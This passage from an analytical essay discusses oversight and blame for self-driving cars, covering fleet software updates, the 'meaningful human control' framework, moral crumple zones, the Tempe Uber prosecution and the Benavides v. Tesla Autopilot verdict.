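Companies hold the evidence, as in the Cruise case. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV used to learn about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. The DMV's new reporting rules help. At the federal level, NHTSA (2026) asked in March to extend its incident reporting for three more years, while requiring less from companies and focusing on the most safety-critical information. But a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything may never appear in a crash report. Road crews and other outsiders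 see some of these incidents and have no reason to hide them. It would still be better for authorities to have direct access to the recorders and check a random sample of drives, including uneventful ones. Companies worry about trade secrets, but an inspector can read the data without publishing it.

The last weakness is that the cars share their software. A fault in Waymo's software is in all 4,488 cars, while a person who misreads a closure is only one bad driver. A company can also use an update to give every car a new rule more or less overnight and be fairly sure that it will be retained, which nobody could do with 4,488 human drivers. In October the Netherlands proposed to make such updates easier by auditing how companies manage their AI, so that they would not need a new approval whenever they changed a model.

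Faster updates also spread new mistakes faster, so a sensible company tries an update on a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears in each car about once every 1,000 days of driving. A two-week trial on 45 cars, about 1% of Waymo's fleet, would reveal it slightly less than half the time. If the trial missed it and every car got the update, the fault would appear four or five times a day across the fleet. To have a 95% chance of catching it within two weeks, the company would need to test the update on about 214 cars.

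## Who is in control, and who is to blame, when no person made the decision?

An engineer who approves an update for a whole fleet never sees most of the manoeuvres it changes. If one of the cars later hits a cyclist while turning, nobody chose to hit her, and probably nobody chose to make the turn. Philosophers and lawyers have criticised both the conclusion that no human was in control and the conclusion that the nearest human should have been, often using arguments first made about weapons and aircraft.

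### Control without approval

"Meaningful human control" began in the debate over autonomous weapons as a demand that people stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Few supporters could say exactly what this required. Some scholars wanted a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, which is a form of per-decision review.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a different test and also applied it to self-driving cars. They argue that a person who is present and takes part in a decision still doesn't control it if they press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or if they misunderstand what the machine can do.

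Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on work by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Roughly, the process that produces the action must be the person's own, and it must be able to respond to good reasons. For example, someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a stranger needs help outside can see the reason to help but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for controlling the machine.

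The first is "tracking", which means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. A system can produce good results without tracking. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To check tracking, we have to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

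The second is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justifiably hold that person responsible. That understanding can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink.

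Neither condition requires anyone to approve a manoeuvre.

### A taxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a woman on a cargo bike. Whether the taxi was under meaningful human control depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| She rode out from behind a van too close for any car to stop | Passes, if the taxi had slowed down enough for a street with parked vans | Passes, if someone understood the remaining risk and answers for it |
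| The software recognised ordinary bicycles but not cargo bikes | Fails | Depends on whether anyone responsible was in a position to know |
| The company set the taxi to turn in front of cyclists to save time | Depends on whose reasons count | Passes, and someone is to blame |
| Engineers knew about the cargo bike problem but left it to managers, who thought the software could cope | Fails | Fails, because nobody both understood the limit and felt responsible |

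The last case is a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation where no moral agent is responsible. This gap can exist even if the company has plenty of staff who are all doing what they think is their job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

The third case exposes a weakness in the account, which allows a system to be under control while serving bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. That makes sense if the purpose is to find someone responsible, but it doesn't protect the cyclist. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore put society's reasons ahead of the individual driver's. The car should always follow society's traffic rules, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but not one driver's private reading of them.

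Requiring an automated taxi to "always" obey traffic rules is too strict. In the German example, the taxi would wait indefinitely behind the broken-down lorry, even though the law lets a supervisor approve a manoeuvre across the solid line.

### Can engineers measure tracking?

Later researchers have tried to make tracking specific enough to test. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, describes an approach that sorts people's reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones, partly following Michon's levels of driving. Respecting regulations is a moral reason, and going home is a strategic one. When a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car tracks that reason only if the driver would consider the lane change smooth.

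Different people's reasons can conflict. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores a vehicle's possible paths against human reasons. A simple version, with invented numbers, could apply to a taxi behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Each path gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each person's reasons, and its total is the weighted average of those scores.

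| Path | Cyclist | Traffic authority | Passenger | Equal weights | Authority counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.67 | **0.75** |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Cross the line to leave more room | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.73** | 0.65 |

The taxi crosses the line when the weights are equal and stays behind when the authority has double weight. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides, months in advance, how the fleet will treat every cyclist it meets. People who see only a number on a slide may not recognize it as a decision, so the company needs to record who chose the weights and why.

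This approach suits software with separate modules, because engineers can write the reasons in explicitly, but it is harder to apply to a single large model. *CARE Drive* (2026) is a framework for testing whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, respond to human reasons when they make driving decisions. In the cargo bike case, a tester could run the same turn with an ordinary bicycle, a cargo bike and an empty lane. If the model yields only to the ordinary bicycle, it has the husky problem.

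*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies drivers who share control with partial automation. It uses behavioural measurements, questionnaires and qualitative evidence to examine how drivers' behaviour relates to their experience of control. Studying both is sensible because a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to do something unexpected.

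Tracing depends more on organisation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes, among other properties, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An auditor could check part of this by asking whether the person who signs the safety case has ever delayed a launch, and what happened to them afterwards.

### The nearest human takes the blame

Many arrangements fail that test because they give a person responsibility without much control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

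Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls an airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible for all of it. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, places the test driver in Tempe in the same position, along with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

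Operators often have real control, and the prospect of blame gives them a reason to use it. If the law excused every supervisor who stopped watching, more of them might stop. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies to people who had limited control, so we have to establish how much control someone had before using it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can cite the human overseer and keep using the system. In an article for Slate, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure for the harm AI causes.

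Green was writing about governments, which can often keep making decisions without an algorithm. On a road, the alternative to an automated car is usually a human driver, who also makes fatal mistakes, so an imperfect system with weak oversight could still save lives. Waymo's early test operators seem to have prevented more contacts than occurred, so human oversight can sometimes work.

Green's argument is stronger against driver assistance. RDW's approval of Tesla's system rests largely on driver monitoring. If owners can defeat the monitoring, the approval loses much of its justification but stays in force. Green would require an agency to show evidence that the oversight works and to submit its reasons to public review before adopting a system, whereas RDW's assessment is confidential.

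*Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II, argues that lawmakers should say what the human is there to do. The person might correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, slow a process down, protect people's dignity, or take responsibility. The person might also be there to preserve human jobs, which the article calls a "warm body" role. The Minneapolis proposal for a monitor in every robotaxi combined this aim with safety.

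It makes sense for the law to name the known jobs and keep a general duty for the rest. The best objection to relying on a list alone is that lawmakers can't foresee every job. California added a duty to answer firefighters' calls within 30 seconds only after robotaxis had blocked emergency vehicles. A broad duty might have covered this from the start, but a company can satisfy a broad duty with almost anything.

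### Does someone at the scene have a special authority?

Supporters of near-time decisions could accept all these criticisms and still want a human there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one view that letting a machine control life and death is wrong in principle, however well it performs. Applied to driving, the argument would be that someone in the car can see the cyclist, may share the danger, has to face her or her family afterwards, and can feel remorse. A company can pay damages and apologise, but it can't feel remorse, and its directors may never learn her name.

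I can't see how better crash statistics would answer this, since it isn't a claim about the number of crashes.

Its weakness is that someone at the scene can have the moral authority to decide but no time to do so, as when a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is 25 metres from a pedestrian.

A human driver who had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, as the Cruise car did, would probably have got out and looked before moving again. The case for having a human conscience at the scene is much stronger for the decision to move again than for the first impact, because there is time to check after a collision.

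### Why did only the test driver face charges in Tempe?

The Tempe case tests Elish's idea because the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was plainly at fault and Uber had made her job harder. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county (Yavapai County Attorney's Office, 2019). The Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. It didn't explain why it had cleared Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

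Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist.

Vasquez had more control than a typical "moral crumple zone", because she had a brake pedal and would have had time to use it if she had been watching the road. But Uber had suppressed the car's emergency braking and left her alone with little supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers need evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do their part. Uber had evidence to the contrary, because it had already caught other drivers breaking its phone rules.

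So Vasquez deserved blame, but she alone faced criminal charges for failures she shared with her employer. The prosecutors may still have been right, because serious crimes usually require proof of what a particular defendant knew or should have known, and at Uber that knowledge was spread among many people. Criminal law can therefore produce a crumple zone even when everyone applies it properly.

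### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

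The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence before trial. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), which gave McGee about 11 seconds at the speed he was travelling. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned him of them nor braked. Autopilot displayed an alert as it shut down 1.65 seconds before the crash. By then the car was about 46 metres away and would have needed 55 metres to stop, even if McGee had braked instantly at 7 m/s².

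McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, but said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He had already had one on that journey. He often got around them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

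An expert for the victims' side agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla was arguably better placed to prevent it during the previous three months.

The victims' side argued that the car should have had three more features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce disputes this in a brief supporting Tesla, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026).

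| Missing feature | What it might have done | Problem with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which limits a system to suitable roads | Kept Autopilot off a rural road of a kind the manual warned against | McGee could still have accelerated and dropped his phone |
| A camera that monitors the driver | Noticed that he was looking down | Few cars had one in 2019 |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Braked for the SUV | The car might also brake for harmless objects and cause a rear-end crash |

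Geofencing seems the hardest of these for Tesla to dismiss, since the company had already told owners where not to use the system. The objection about causation is still serious, because other drivers had crashed at the same junction without Autopilot, and the victims' experts couldn't say that McGee would have ignored his phone in an ordinary car.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla owes about three quarters of the total damages for a third of the fault because compensation follows each party's share of the harm, while punitive damages are meant to punish and deter.

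The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The appeal appears to still be pending.

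The verdict may partly reflect who was hurt. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Other cases have ended without a jury verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading". The terms are confidential, so other courts and manufacturers cannot use the settlement as a guide to dividing the blame.

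### Can the company answer for everything?

When a car has no driver, there is no one like McGee to share the blame, and the simplest solution is to hold a company responsible. Britain's law holds a company responsible for the driving itself and gives the user-in-charge broad immunity, while Germany makes the vehicle's keeper pay even without fault. The woman on the cargo bike could then receive compensation without proving which line of software, sensor or employee had failed.

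Compensation alone may not make the taxis safer. Suppose correcting a fault costs $10 million and would prevent ten crashes that would each cost the company $500,000. A company that considers only money would leave the fault in place and pay $5 million. An authority has to be able to order the correction, or take the taxis off the road, even when the correction would cost the company more than the crashes.

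Several companies may also be involved. One might write the software, another supply the sensors, and a third run the taxis. The law can make one of them pay the cyclist first and recover the money from the others later, so she doesn't have to argue over which company was at fault. But if none of them can reproduce the failure, they may divide the cost without anyone finding out what to correct.

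An end-to-end model makes this more likely, because its errors can be hard to trace to a cause. The tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do and what harm it may cause, but it doesn't require engineers to explain every output. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result because they chose to rely on the coin, even though nobody can explain why it landed on heads. A company makes a similar choice when it puts a system it can't fully explain on public roads, although the system is much more likely than a coin toss to produce a good result.

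Some crashes may still be nobody's fault in the moral sense. If the company tested the taxi thoroughly, disclosed its limits and acted on every warning, it could owe the cyclist money without deserving blame. Her family might find that hard to accept and want a named person to answer for the crash. That person could be the executive who signed the safety case. But if the executive had no real power to stop the launch, blaming them would have the same problem as blaming a driver who had little control over the car.
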